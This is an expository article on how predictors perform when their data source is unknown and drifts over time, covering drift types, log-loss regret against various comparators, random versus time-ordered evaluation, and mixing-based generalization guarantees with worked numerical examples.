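# How learning systems perform when their input source is unknown and changes over time

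## Sources that change and how predictions are scored

Learning systems such as spam filters, demand forecasting models, diagnostic tools and language models use past data to make predictions about new data. Developers usually test a system on data from the same place and period as its training data, and most of the theory assumes that a single unchanging process generates both past and future data. Once the system is in use, nobody knows exactly what process generates its inputs, and that process changes as seasons pass, new products appear, sensors wear out and spammers rewrite their messages. Researchers in information theory, statistics and machine learning have all studied how well systems can predict under these conditions, often using different names for the same thing.

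### Sources

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) defines a *source*, a term from information theory, as a rule that gives a probability to every finite string of symbols. The probability of a string must equal the total probability of all the strings that extend it by one symbol. The probability of the next symbol, given everything before it, is then the probability of the string with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the string without it. The learner sees the string but not the rule. For example, a town's weather, recorded each evening as "rain" or "dry", is a source. For a classifier, each symbol is a pair, such as an e-mail and the correct answer "spam".

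The simplest sources produce *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.) data. Rolls of one die are the standard example, because every roll has the same odds and no roll affects another. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, traces the i.i.d. assumption back to Jacob Bernoulli, who needed it to state his law of large numbers. Leibniz objected in his letters to Bernoulli that causes change over time, and so probabilities do too.

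Data are *exchangeable*, a weaker condition than being i.i.d., if the sequence is equally likely to appear in any order, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally puts it. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable because every ordering has the same probability, but they are not independent, since the ace of spades cannot turn up twice. Tosses of a coin picked blindly from a bag of coins with different biases are also exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence depends on how many heads it contains and not on their order. They are not independent either, since early heads are evidence about which coin was picked. De Finetti's theorem, which Vovk reviews, states that every infinite exchangeable source amounts to picking an i.i.d. source at random, as in the coin example, and running it forever. Exchangeable data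 cannot contain a trend, because a trend would make some orderings more likely than others.

A source is *stationary* if its probabilities do not depend on when one starts observing. The temperature inside a refrigerator with a working thermostat is an example. It rises and falls, and each minute's reading is close to the last, so the order of readings matters, but the probabilities are the same whether measurement starts on Tuesday or Friday. The temperature outdoors is not stationary, since July differs from December. Many theorems also require *mixing*, which means that events far apart in time are nearly independent.

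A source is stationary if every pattern has the same odds of appearing no matter when observation begins. Suppose a machine has a hidden switch that flips with probability 1 in 500 at each step. The machine emits mostly ones in one position and mostly zeros in the other, so its output comes in long stretches of each, and anyone who watches for a few hundred steps may well see what looks like an abrupt change. The source is still stationary if the switch is equally likely to start in either position. A *piecewise stationary* source, by contrast, consists of consecutive segments, each with a stationary source of its own, and nothing in the data marks the boundaries. Genewein and colleagues chose this kind of source partly because written documents often switch topic without an explicit signal.

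### What can change

*Drift* is any change in the source over time. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, formally defines it as a change in the joint distribution of input and answer. This definition covers problems that need different treatment, so it helps to identify which part of the distribution has changed.

Sometimes only the inputs change, which is usually called *covariate shift*. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on images from sunny days. Rain and snow produce images unlike those it was trained on, though what counts as a car stays the same.

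In *label shift*, the frequency of the answers changes instead. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector that a clinic trains in August, on records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. One plausible explanation is that more people have pneumonia but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. The same X-ray would then imply a higher chance of pneumonia. Suppose some shadow is 20 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. A patient with the shadow has about a 2% chance of pneumonia at a base rate of 0.1%, and about a 51% chance at a base rate of 5%. A detector trained at August's base rate will therefore tend to miss cases in January, which is why Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true January rate is above 5%.

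Finally, the relation between input and answer can change. A patient on a long course of a drug may develop resistance, so that the same dose has less effect. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes how job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness change their meaning over the years. It also describes an extreme case in which the stream of pet photographs stays the same, but overnight every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. A system that sees only the photographs cannot detect this change. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, observe that one can detect a change in the inputs without knowing the correct answers, while detecting a change in the relation typically requires them. They add that real changes often belong to several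 categories at once.

The observed relation can change even when every mechanism that produces the answer stays the same. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give mostly to severe cases. Severe cases recover less often, so the treatment looks worse in the records than it is. If the records omit severity, an influx of milder patients changes the link between treatment and recovery, even though the treatment works exactly as before for a patient of given severity. A system that only forecasts recovery must adapt to this change, but the same adaptation could mislead a doctor deciding whom to treat.

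Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists the competing names in a table, where *concept shift* can mean a changed relation, any change in the joint distribution, or a sudden change.

### How it changes

A source can change abruptly, at a *change point*. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites examples such as a component failing in a control system, markets becoming more volatile after a central bank announcement, and a disease spreading differently after a government intervenes in an epidemic.

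A source can also change gradually, like the images from a traffic camera whose lens slowly wears. Researchers who work on data streams distinguish two kinds of slow change. In *gradual* drift, in the narrow sense, the old and new sources coexist for a while and more and more of the data come from the new one, as with web traffic during the switch from one phone model to the next. In *incremental* drift, one source changes continuously into another, as with the lens. Incremental drift is especially hard to detect, according to *Active learning for data streams* (2023), because data points from the transition period hardly differ from one another.

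Changes can also recur. A shop's recommendation system that learned over the winter keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas, but if its operators erase what it learned, it has to relearn it the following December. When the period is known, treating each point in the cycle as a separate source removes much of the difficulty. For example, temperatures on 20 December follow roughly the same distribution each year, so one can treat a daily record as 365 interleaved stationary sources. However, each source supplies only one new value a year.

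### Log loss

Comparing predictors requires a score. *Log loss* is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened, measured in bits. If the forecast for rain is 0.9, the loss is 0.15 bits when it rains and 3.32 bits when it does not. A forecast of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit either way. A predictor that gives probability 0 to something that then happens has an infinite loss.

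Over a whole sequence, the log losses sum to minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to that sequence. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that a predictor can also serve as a compression scheme, and that the length of the compressed data equals this sum, up to rounding to a whole number of bits. This is why so much of the theory of prediction under an unknown source, including the classic overview by Merhav and Feder (1998), *Universal Prediction*, developed alongside the theory of data compression.

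On average, no forecast does better than the true probability. If a one has true probability p and the forecast is q, then

expected loss = −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q),

and this is smallest at q = p. What remains there is the *entropy* of the symbol, a loss that comes from chance alone. The rest is

excess loss = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and the sum of such excesses is one form of *regret*, the general name for a predictor's loss minus that of some comparator.

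### A stream that changes once

A stream of 1,000 zeros and ones might produce a one with probability 0.9 at each of the first 500 steps and 0.1 at each of the last 500. At every step, a predictor uses the share of ones so far as its probability that the next symbol is a one.

Just after the change the record holds about 450 ones in 500 symbols, so the forecast is 0.9 while the true probability is 0.1. A one now costs −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits and a zero costs −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits. The arithmetic is:

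- expected loss: 0.1 × 0.152 + 0.9 × 3.322 = 3.005 bits
- lowest possible loss: 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits
- excess: 3.005 − 0.469 = 2.536, or about 2.54 bits per symbol

By step 1,000 the second half has contributed about 50 more ones. The share is 500 in 1,000, the forecast is 0.5, and the loss is 1 bit whatever comes next. The excess is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The same calculation at points in between gives the following:

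| Symbols since the change | Forecast | Expected loss (bits) | Excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 3.005 | 2.536 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.928 | 1.459 |
| 250 | 0.63 | 1.369 | 0.900 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.531 |

The forecast recovers very slowly. After k symbols of the new segment it is about 0.1 + 400/(500 + k), so the segment would have to last 39,500 symbols for the forecast to come within 0.01 of the true value. A longer first segment would slow the recovery further.

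In practice, one adds half a count to each symbol so that the forecast is never exactly 0 or 1. This gives the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, a standard tool for a source with one fixed but unknown probability. On the 1,000-symbol stream, its total loss is about 1,005 bits, compared with about 469 for forecasts that use the true probabilities and 1,000 for a predictor that always forecasts 0.5. The KT estimator does poorly because it gives the same probability to every ordering of the same symbols, a property called exchangeability. Shuffling the stream would not change its total loss, even though all the useful structure here is in the order. Genewein and colleagues note that the estimator cannot handle a source that changes.

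*Predictive Self-Entropy in Dirichlet Universal Coding* (2026) studies the difference between the actual loss and the loss implied by the forecasts' own uncertainty. Just after the change, a forecast of 0.9 implies an expected loss of 0.469 bits, but the actual loss is 3.005 bits, so anyone who monitors the gap will notice it quickly. At step 1,000, the forecast of 0.5 implies an expected loss of 1 bit, which matches the actual loss, even though more than half of that loss is still avoidable.

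Some of the error at a change point occurs regardless of the choice of predictor, though. Dudley and colleagues trained neural networks on sequences that switch from one linear rule to another. The error of every version jumped at the switch, even for the version given the switch's exact position in advance, because knowing when a rule will change does not reveal the new rule.

Ordinary training and testing assume that none of this happens, because the assumption makes a test easy to interpret. If past and future examples are exchangeable, the examples that developers hold back for testing are as good as future ones, and the average error on them estimates the error in use, with no further knowledge of the source. Without that assumption, something else has to connect past and future. If the source may change in arbitrary ways, the task is impossible, as Dive into Deep Learning and Lipton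 and colleagues both stress. Vovk is unsure whether i.i.d. data are the right starting point, but grants that more realistic cases may reduce to them in some way and that the algorithms developed under the assumption are powerful. The usual procedure also hides any violation of the assumption. Developers commonly split their data at random, which puts examples from every period into both the training set and the test set. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle real streams specifically to remove any drift. If the stream above is split at random, a model that has learned to forecast 0.5 loses 1 bit per symbol in both training and testing, with no sign that anything is wrong. If the model is instead trained on the first 500 symbols and tested on the last 500, the loss rises from 0.47 bits per symbol in training to 3 in testing.

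## What performance is compared with

On the two-segment stream, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator has a regret of about 5 bits against the best fixed forecast, but about 536 bits against a predictor that knows the source. Readers therefore need to know the comparator to interpret a regret figure.

The table lists five comparators and their losses on a stream with exactly 450 ones in the first half and 50 in the second.

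| Comparator | Information it uses | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Known source | the true probability at every step | 469 |
| Known change points | when the source changes, but not the two probabilities | 479 |
| Informed Bayes | which sources are possible and how likely each one is | at most 489 |
| Best forecast with one switch | the whole stream, in hindsight | 469 |
| Best fixed forecast | the whole stream, in hindsight | 1,000 |

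A learner with zero regret against the best fixed forecast still has a regret of 531 bits against the known source. If the stream kept alternating every 500 symbols, the KT estimator's regret against the best fixed forecast would grow only logarithmically, while its regret against the known source would grow by about half a bit per symbol. Theorists usually count a learner as successful if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning that regret per step goes to zero. By that standard, the KT estimator succeeds against fixed forecasts on every binary sequence, including this one.

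Nobody could use the two hindsight comparators as predictors, because choosing them requires seeing the data first. They can do slightly better than the known source. If the first half happened to contain 460 ones, the best forecast for it in hindsight would be 0.92, which loses 1.7 bits less than the true probability of 0.9.

### Averaging over possible sources

The KT estimator forecasts a one with probability

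(number of ones so far + ½) / (number of symbols so far + 1).

The formula gives a one a probability of 0.5 at the start and 0.75 after a single one. It comes from a weighted average over all coins, from those that never produce a one to those that always do. Coins with biases near 0 and 1 start with the largest weights, and each coin's weight then rises or falls according to how well it has predicted the data.

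Averaging over several candidate predictors works because the probability the average gives to a sequence is at least any one candidate's weight times the probability that candidate gives to it. The average's loss therefore exceeds that candidate's loss by at most log₂(1/weight). With eight equally weighted candidates, the regret against the best one is at most 3 bits, however long the sequence.

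There are infinitely many possible biases, so the regret against the best one grows, but slowly. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues) gives a bound of ½ log₂ n + 1 bits on every binary sequence of length n. No other method can do much better. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) reviews Krichevsky's proof that for every predictor there is some coin on which the expected excess is at least ½ log₂ n bits, up to a constant. The choice of starting weights matters a little. Laplace's older rule weights all biases equally, which amounts to adding a whole count to each symbol instead of half a count. On 500 zeros in a row it loses 9.0 bits, compared with 5.3 for the KT estimator.

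*Informed Bayes* applies the same averaging to any family of sources. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, define it as the Bayesian predictor that has the source family and the prior probabilities, but not the parameters of the sequence at hand. If P(x | θ) is the probability of a sequence x under the source with parameters θ, and π is the prior, then informed Bayes gives x the probability

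Q(x) = ∫ P(x | θ) π(θ) dθ.

When sequences come from that family and prior, no predictor that sees the same symbols has a lower expected loss than informed Bayes. This makes informed Bayes a fairer baseline than the known source, because it includes the unavoidable loss from having to learn which source is present. It also provides a way to measure how much prior knowledge helps. For coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, Feder and Urbanke compared a Bayesian predictor that considered only those two biases with one that considered every bias equally likely. Knowing the two options saved 2.29 bits over 256 predictions.

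The guarantee holds only on average over the prior. Someone who happened to forecast 0.9 for 500 steps and 0.1 for the next 500 would beat informed Bayes on the two-segment stream, but would do terribly on most other streams. Two Bayesian predictors can also give different forecasts because their priors differ. Genewein and colleagues used one whose prior puts a change at the midpoint of the sequence with probability ½, another at the midpoint of each half with probability ½, and so on. Under that prior, a single change at the midpoint of the sequence has probability ½ × ½ × ½, so encoding its location takes 3 bits, compared with about 10 if every position is equally likely. On data drawn from this prior, a Bayesian predictor with a different prior over change points did well, but not as well as the first.

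If the true source lies outside the family, informed Bayes can fail permanently. Feder and Urbanke built a family of sources with 64 symbols, in which each symbol stands for a pair of letters that evolve independently, and then scrambled which symbol stood for which pair. In one such test, informed Bayes still lost about 2.3 bits per symbol more than the known source after 1,024 symbols, and more data would not have removed the gap. The KT estimator also fails this way on the two-segment stream, because it is informed Bayes for a family of coins whose bias never changes, and the stream does not belong to that family.

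Nobody can write down the family of sources and the prior for e-mail or ordinary text. Feder and Urbanke accept that when a model's training data are not fresh samples from a stable class of sources, there is no informed Bayes predictor to compare the model with.

### The cost of not knowing the source

On the two-segment stream, the table's informed Bayes uses the family of sources that change once, with the change equally likely at any of the 999 possible positions. The two biases are unknown and weighted as in the KT estimator. The extra loss of informed Bayes over the known source has two parts.

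- **The biases.** Each one costs about ½ log₂ 500 = 4.5 bits to learn. The exact figure for the KT estimator is 4.8 bits per segment.
- **The change point.** Since each position has prior probability 1/999, locating the change costs at most log₂ 999, or about 10 bits.

The total is 4.5 + 4.5 + 10 = 19 bits, plus small constants.

The ½ in ½ log₂ n comes from how precisely a bias can be estimated. After n symbols the error is roughly 1/√n, so only about √n different biases can be distinguished (about 22 for 500 symbols), and specifying one of them takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits. A change point can usually be located to within a few symbols, so there are on the order of n distinguishable positions, and specifying one takes log₂ n bits. Merhav and Feder show that, in general, the number of extra bits that can't be avoided when the source is unknown depends on the effective number of distinguishable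 sources in the class.

Nobody can avoid this cost by designing a better predictor. Merhav (1993), in *On the minimum description length principle for sources with piecewise constant parameters*, proved that the extra loss on a source with finitely many abrupt changes is at least about

½ log₂ n bits for each unknown parameter of each segment, plus log₂ n bits for each change,

where n is the length of the whole sequence. For the stream this gives ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 + 10 = 30 − 10 = 20 bits, one more than the count above because the formula uses log₂ 1,000 in place of log₂ 500 for the biases. The theorem describes long sequences, so a difference of one bit at this length has no significance. Merhav's bound holds for almost every combination of biases and change points. It is therefore much stronger than a statement about the worst case, and leaves room only for lucky exceptions such as the forecaster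 who guessed 0.9 and then 0.1. The bound is also attainable. Merhav showed that a sequential method can reach it without knowing n in advance, and Shamir and Merhav (1999), in *Low-complexity sequential lossless coding for piecewise-stationary memoryless sources*, gave a method that reaches it with computation per symbol that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

The KT estimator's loss is 536 bits higher than that of a predictor that knows the source. Only about 20 of those bits come from not knowing the source. The rest come from assuming that the source never changes.

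This favourable result depends on changes being rare. If the source changed about every ten symbols, learning a new bias and locating the change would add roughly ½ log₂ 10 + log₂ 10 ≈ 5 bits to the loss in each segment. Knowing the bias saves 5.3 bits per ten symbols compared with always forecasting 0.5, so the net gain would be only about 0.3 bits per segment, and the constants ignored here would cancel it.

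### Comparators that change over time

*Dynamic regret* is regret against a comparator that may change from step to step. If xₜ is the learner's forecast at step t, uₜ is the comparator's forecast, and ℓₜ is the loss at that step, then over T steps

dynamic regret = Σₜ [ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(uₜ)].

When all the uₜ are equal, this is the usual regret against a fixed comparator, called *static* regret. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes that a guarantee on dynamic regret is strictly stronger, because the changing comparators include all the fixed ones.

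György, Linder and Lugosi (2011), in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*, treat each sequence of choices as a single large predictor. With N basic predictors, n steps and at most m switches, the number of such sequences is

Σⱼ C(n − 1, j) × N × (N − 1)ʲ, summed over j from 0 to m,

where C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to place j switches. Suppose the two basic predictors always forecast 0.9 and 0.1. With at most one switch in 1,000 steps there are 2,000 sequences. Averaging over them with equal weights costs at most log₂ 2,000 = 11 bits more than the best one, so the total loss on the stream is at most 480 bits. With no limit on switches there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, and the guarantee allows an excess of 1,000 bits. A constant forecast of 0.5 never loses more than 1,000 bits in total, so this guarantee is useless.

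No method can guarantee small dynamic regret on arbitrary sequences if the comparator may change freely, so every useful guarantee limits how much it may change. Suppose the data come from a fair coin. Every predictor then has an expected loss of at least 1 bit per symbol. A comparator chosen in hindsight can give a one probability 0.9 before every one and 0.1 before every zero, and it loses only 0.152 bits per symbol. The expected dynamic regret is therefore at least 848 bits over 1,000 steps, and it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Merhav and Feder point out that every sequence has a perfect predictor in hindsight, so a comparator that may use any forecasts loses nothing. For log loss, György and colleagues cite a lower bound of order (C + 1) log n on the worst-case regret over n steps against the best comparator sequence with at most C switches.

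Counting switches is a poor measure of gradual drift. If the probability of a one slides from 0.9 to 0.1 in 800 steps of 0.001, a comparator that follows it exactly switches 800 times. The usual alternative is the *path length*, the total distance that the comparator moves:

P = Σₜ |uₜ − uₜ₋₁|, summed over t from 2 to T.

The path length is 0.8 for the slide and also 0.8 for a single jump from 0.9 to 0.1. Patel (2026), in *When Is Tracking Affordable?*, restates the known result for convex losses whose slope is at most G, with choices at most a distance D apart. The best achievable dynamic regret in the worst case is of order

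G √(D (D + P) T).

This is sublinear only if the path length grows more slowly than T. (Log loss has no maximum slope near 0 and 1, so the result applies to it only if forecasts stay away from those extremes.)

The choice of comparator matters because a comparator can change often even when the source never does. Suppose a coin always produces ones with probability 0.9. In hindsight, the best forecast for each toss is its actual outcome, so a comparator that makes these forecasts switches between 0 and 1 about 180 times in 1,000 tosses. *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) calls regret against the best choice at every step *worst-case* dynamic regret, and regret against any sequence of choices *universal* dynamic regret. On noisy data, the worst-case version penalises a learner for failing to predict random outcomes. The universal version makes more sense, with the source's true probabilities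 as the comparator.

*An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2024) proves that no algorithm can provide a guarantee based on the squares of the comparator's steps that holds for arbitrary comparators. Such a guarantee would give a much smaller regret bound for slow drift, because the squares of the 800 small steps sum to 0.0008, compared with 0.64 for the single jump. The proof uses the fact that, for linear losses, dynamic regret is the same as static regret in a larger space, where each point represents a whole sequence of choices. György and colleagues' large predictors use the same idea.

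### Random splits, time-ordered tests and predict-then-learn scoring

Outside simulations, nobody knows the true probabilities, so developers cannot calculate regret against the true source. Instead, they compare models on held-out data, and their choice of that data determines what the comparison estimates.

A random split estimates the loss on another example from the same mixture of periods as the training data. This can lead developers to choose the wrong model. Suppose they have 1,000 symbols from the two-segment stream and are choosing between a forecast of 0.5, based on all the data, and a forecast of 0.1, based on the data since the change. The expected losses in bits per symbol are:

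| Test data | Forecast 0.5 | Forecast 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole stream | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Last 200 symbols | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Future data, if the source returns to its first state | 1.00 | 3.00 |

On the random sample, 0.5 looks better than 0.1 because half of the sample comes from a source that no longer exists. If the current source stays the same, 0.1 is a much better choice.

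A random split can also make a flexible model look better than it is. Suppose a model uses the time of each symbol to forecast it from its neighbours, and the test set is a random fifth of the stream. A test symbol just after the change then has many training symbols shortly after it that show the new bias, so the model's test loss can be close to 0.47 bits per symbol even around the change. In use, the model has no later symbols to learn from, so its first forecasts after a change will be much worse.

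A *time-ordered test* avoids this by using only test data that are later than all the training data. It estimates how a frozen model, one whose weights do not change after training, performs over one period after its training data end. The result applies to future use only if the source changes about as much then as it did during the test. The usual error bars do not cover this uncertainty. For the forecast of 0.1, the standard error from 200 test symbols is about 0.07 bits, but the loss rises by 2.5 bits if the source returns to its first state. Two hundred symbols are a reasonable sample of a coin's tosses, but they cover only one stretch of the source's history. Developers can learn more by repeating the test with several cut-off dates and by leaving the same gap between training and test data as they expect between training and use.

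If a system keeps learning while in use, evaluators can score it on the entire stream. In *predict-then-learn* scoring, or *prequential* evaluation, the system makes a forecast at each step, evaluators record the loss, and the system then learns from the correct answer, so no forecast depends on later data. The score measures the whole learning procedure, including how quickly it recovers from changes, whereas a time-ordered test of a frozen model measures a single set of weights. If answers arrive late in practice, as when a lender waits a year to see whether a borrower repays, the evaluation must delay them too, or the score will be too good.

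Merhav and Feder trace this approach to the statistician Philip Dawid, who proposed it to test statistical models. If a model is right, its forecasts should match the data in ways that probability theory predicts. For example, the average forecast for a one should approach the actual share of ones. The KT estimator fails this check on the two-segment stream. Its average forecast over the 1,000 steps is about 0.77, while the share of ones is 0.5. In the second half alone, its average forecast is 0.65, while the share of ones is 0.1.

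Past scores may still be a poor guide to the next ones. After 500 symbols, the KT estimator's average loss is 0.48 bits per symbol, but over the next 100 symbols it averages about 2.4. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, studied how far performance on a stream of T steps can differ from expected performance one step ahead, and found a gap of order

1/√T + C/T,

where C is the total amount by which the source moves during the stream, measured by how easily one can tell successive distributions apart. The first term is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as data accumulate. The second is the average movement per step, and it does not shrink if the source keeps moving at a steady rate. Zaichyk also proved that, for some families of sources, no analysis can remove the second term, and that the record of past performance may not reveal how large its effect is. Since C/T averages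 over the whole stream, a single abrupt change adds little to it, even though the losses just after that change can be several times higher than before.

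## Guarantees that assume mixing or stationarity

Past scores are easy to interpret when the data are i.i.d. If 100,000 losses between 0 and 1 are drawn independently from one distribution, Hoeffding's inequality puts their average within 0.0043 of the expected loss with probability at least 95%. Hourly temperatures and share prices depend on the values just before them, so 100,000 of them usually contain much less information than 100,000 independent draws. Theorists have mostly handled this dependence by assuming that the source is stationary and mixing. They can then calculate how many independent observations the record is equivalent to and apply the i.i.d. theorems to that smaller number.

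### The β-mixing coefficient

The *β-mixing coefficient* β(k) measures how much the past can change the odds of events that begin k steps later. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, define it for a stationary source as

β(k) = supₙ E[ sup_A |P(A | observations up to step n) − P(A)| ],

where A is any event that depends only on observations from step n + k onwards. For each possible past, one finds the later event whose probability that past changes most, and then averages the size of the change over all pasts. The coefficient is 0 for independent data and never exceeds 1. A source is β-mixing if β(k) goes to zero as the gap k grows. A stricter condition, φ-mixing, uses the worst past instead of the average one.

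In the machine whose hidden switch flips with probability 1 in 500 at each step, knowing the switch's position now raises the probability of finding it in the same position k steps later from ½ to ½ + ½ × 0.996ᵏ. The coefficient is therefore at most ½ × 0.996ᵏ, which is 0.067 for a gap of 500 steps and 0.009 for a gap of 1,000. Because the coefficient shrinks by a constant factor per step, the machine is *exponentially* mixing. Under *algebraic* (or polynomial) mixing, the coefficient falls only as fast as 1/kʳ for some r, so the past matters for much longer.

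### Yu's blocking argument

Most proofs for mixing sources use a technique that Bin Yu described in 1994 and goes back to Bernstein in 1927. Suppose there are 100,000 observations and β(k) = exp(−k/50).

1. Cut the record into consecutive blocks of 470 observations. This gives 212 blocks, with 360 observations left over.
2. Drop every second block. The 106 remaining blocks have 470 observations between each one and the next.
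3. Replace the last remaining block with an imaginary block that has the same distribution but is independent of all the others. The earlier blocks ended 470 steps before it began, so the replacement changes the probability of any event by at most β(470) = exp(−9.4) = 0.000083.
4. Repeat this for the block before it, and so on. After 105 replacements all 106 blocks are independent, and no probability has changed by more than 105 × 0.000083 = 0.009.
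5. Apply a theorem about independent data to the 106 blocks, and add 0.009 to the probability that its conclusion is false.

In general, for μ blocks and any quantity h whose absolute value is at most M, Yu's lemma as Mohri and Rostamizadeh restate it is

|E[h] with the real blocks − E[h] with independent blocks| ≤ (μ − 1) × M × β(gap).

In the example, h is 1 if the theorem's conclusion is false and 0 otherwise, so M = 1.

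The average loss within a block is a single number between 0 and 1. For a predictor chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with 106 such numbers gives a margin of 0.13, about 30 times as wide as the i.i.d. margin. If developers use the same record to choose among 1,000 predictors, the margin grows to 0.22. The block length involves a trade-off:

| Block length | Blocks kept | Added failure probability | Margin at 95% before the addition |
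|---|---|---|---|
| 235 | 212 | 1.92 (useless) | 0.09 |
| 350 | 142 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 470 | 106 | 0.009 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.0000001 | 0.19 |

The same argument works separately for the odd and the even blocks, so dropping half the data is unnecessary. Using both halves roughly doubles the added failure probability, to 0.018.

The result is still pessimistic. If the correlation between losses k steps apart also falls like exp(−k/50), the average of all 100,000 losses is about as precise as an average of 1,000 independent ones. Blocking counts only 106 observations, because it treats each block as one no matter how much the losses inside it vary.

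The argument so far concerns the expected loss on a fresh example that is independent of the record, but a forecaster needs the expected loss on the next observation, which depends on the record. Mohri and Rostamizadeh noted that all the earlier machine learning studies they knew of had used the independent example, even when the task was forecasting. They bounded the difference between the two expected losses for *stable* learning algorithms, those for which changing one training example changes the loss on any example by at most a small amount s. If the learner ignored the last b observations, its loss would change by at most b × s. The next observation would then be almost independent of the remaining training data, and treating it as fully independent would change the expected loss by at most β(b) times the largest possible loss. With s = 0.00001 and b = 470, the two expected losses differ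 by at most 0.0048 on average over training records.

### How the guarantee fails

Suppose someone picks a coin at random, with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and then tosses it forever. The source is stationary, but it never mixes. A long run of past tosses shows which coin was picked, so it moves the probability that most later tosses are ones from ½ to nearly 0 or nearly 1, however long the gap. The coefficient therefore stays at ½ for every k, and the blocking argument adds 105 × ½ = 52.5 to the bound on the failure probability, so the guarantee is meaningless.

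After 100,000 tosses of the 0.8 coin, a learner that forecasts 0.8 loses 0.72 bits per toss. The same forecast would lose 1.92 bits per toss on the other coin, and the record contains no information about that coin. Whether this failure matters depends on how people use the forecasts. A factory that keeps running the machine it collected data from is like someone who keeps tossing the same coin, so the record is an excellent guide. A company that ships the model to a second factory may, in effect, have switched to the other coin. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, cite a result by Shalizi and Kontorovich that extends learning guarantees to mixtures of mixing sources, including this two-coin source.

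Ergodicity is a weaker condition than mixing, but it still rules out the two-coin case. In an *ergodic* source, long-run averages come out the same in every run. *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (Hanneke and Yang, 2015) describes a theorem by Adams and Nobel for stationary ergodic sources. For classes of predictors that are not too flexible, choosing whichever predictor did best on the record eventually gives the lowest expected loss in the class. However, ergodicity alone puts no limit on how slowly the averages settle, so it gives no error margin for 100,000 observations or any other number.

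Mixing can also fail where learning is easy. One example is a process that starts at a random number between 0 and 1 and, at each step, halves the current number and then adds either 0 or ½ on the toss of a fair coin. After k steps the starting number affects the current one by at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than a millionth after 20 steps. But knowing the starting number narrows the current one to 2ᵏ exact values, and without that knowledge the probability of landing on any of them is zero. So β(k) = 1 for every k. Kuznetsov and Mohri mention that simple processes of this type may not mix, and that models with long memory may mix arbitrarily slowly or not at all. They also object that the definition of mixing ignores the loss and the class of predictors. The definition therefore counts differences in the twentieth decimal place, which have no effect on most predictions.

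A changing source can violate stationarity while mixing perfectly. The two-segment stream consists of independent symbols, so β(k) = 0 for every gap and blocking carries no penalty. But the average over the first segment accurately estimates a quantity that stops being relevant at step 501. A steady trend causes the same problem, because an average over the record describes its middle and the next observation lies beyond its end. One-off events such as a new tax law are even harder to handle, since the record contains no earlier instance to learn from.

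Some violations are minor. Kuznetsov and Mohri point out that a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, can be non-stationary solely because of how it started. If the machine's hidden switch always starts in the same position, the early output is unrepresentative, but after 1,000 steps the probability of each position is within 0.01 of ½.

### Whether one run can confirm the assumption

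A single run cannot show whether a source mixes. Suppose one source always tosses a coin with bias 0.8, and a second picks a coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, then tosses only that coin. When the second source picks the 0.8 coin, its output has the same distribution as the first source's. The mixing coefficient is 0 for the first source and ½ for the second, but no test on such a run can distinguish them, even if the run is infinitely long.

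Assuming that the source mixes at some unknown speed is not enough either. If the hidden switch flips with probability 1 in 10 million per step, the source is exponentially mixing, but a run of 100,000 steps has a 99% chance of containing no flip. Such a run looks like the output of an ordinary coin. Inferring from it that a gap of 470 steps makes blocks nearly independent would be badly wrong, because the true β(470) is almost ½.

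Researchers can measure the mixing coefficient if they assume enough about the source's structure. According to Mohri and Rostamizadeh, they can check mixing and estimate its parameters in some cases, such as Gaussian and Markov processes. If the switch were visible and the source were known to be a two-state Markov chain, an analyst could count flips. About 200 flips in 100,000 steps would imply a rate near 1 in 500, which determines the coefficient at every gap. But this estimate depends on the assumption that the chain has only two states, which excludes a second switch that flips once in 10 million steps, and the data cannot settle whether that assumption holds.

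### Mixing conditions on the losses alone

*Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) replaces β-mixing with a weaker condition. It requires that each predictor's expected loss on the current observation, given everything up to d steps ago, is at most φ_d below its overall expected loss. In the halving example, a loss that changes no faster than the number itself satisfies this with φ_d = 2⁻ᵈ, even though β(d) = 1.

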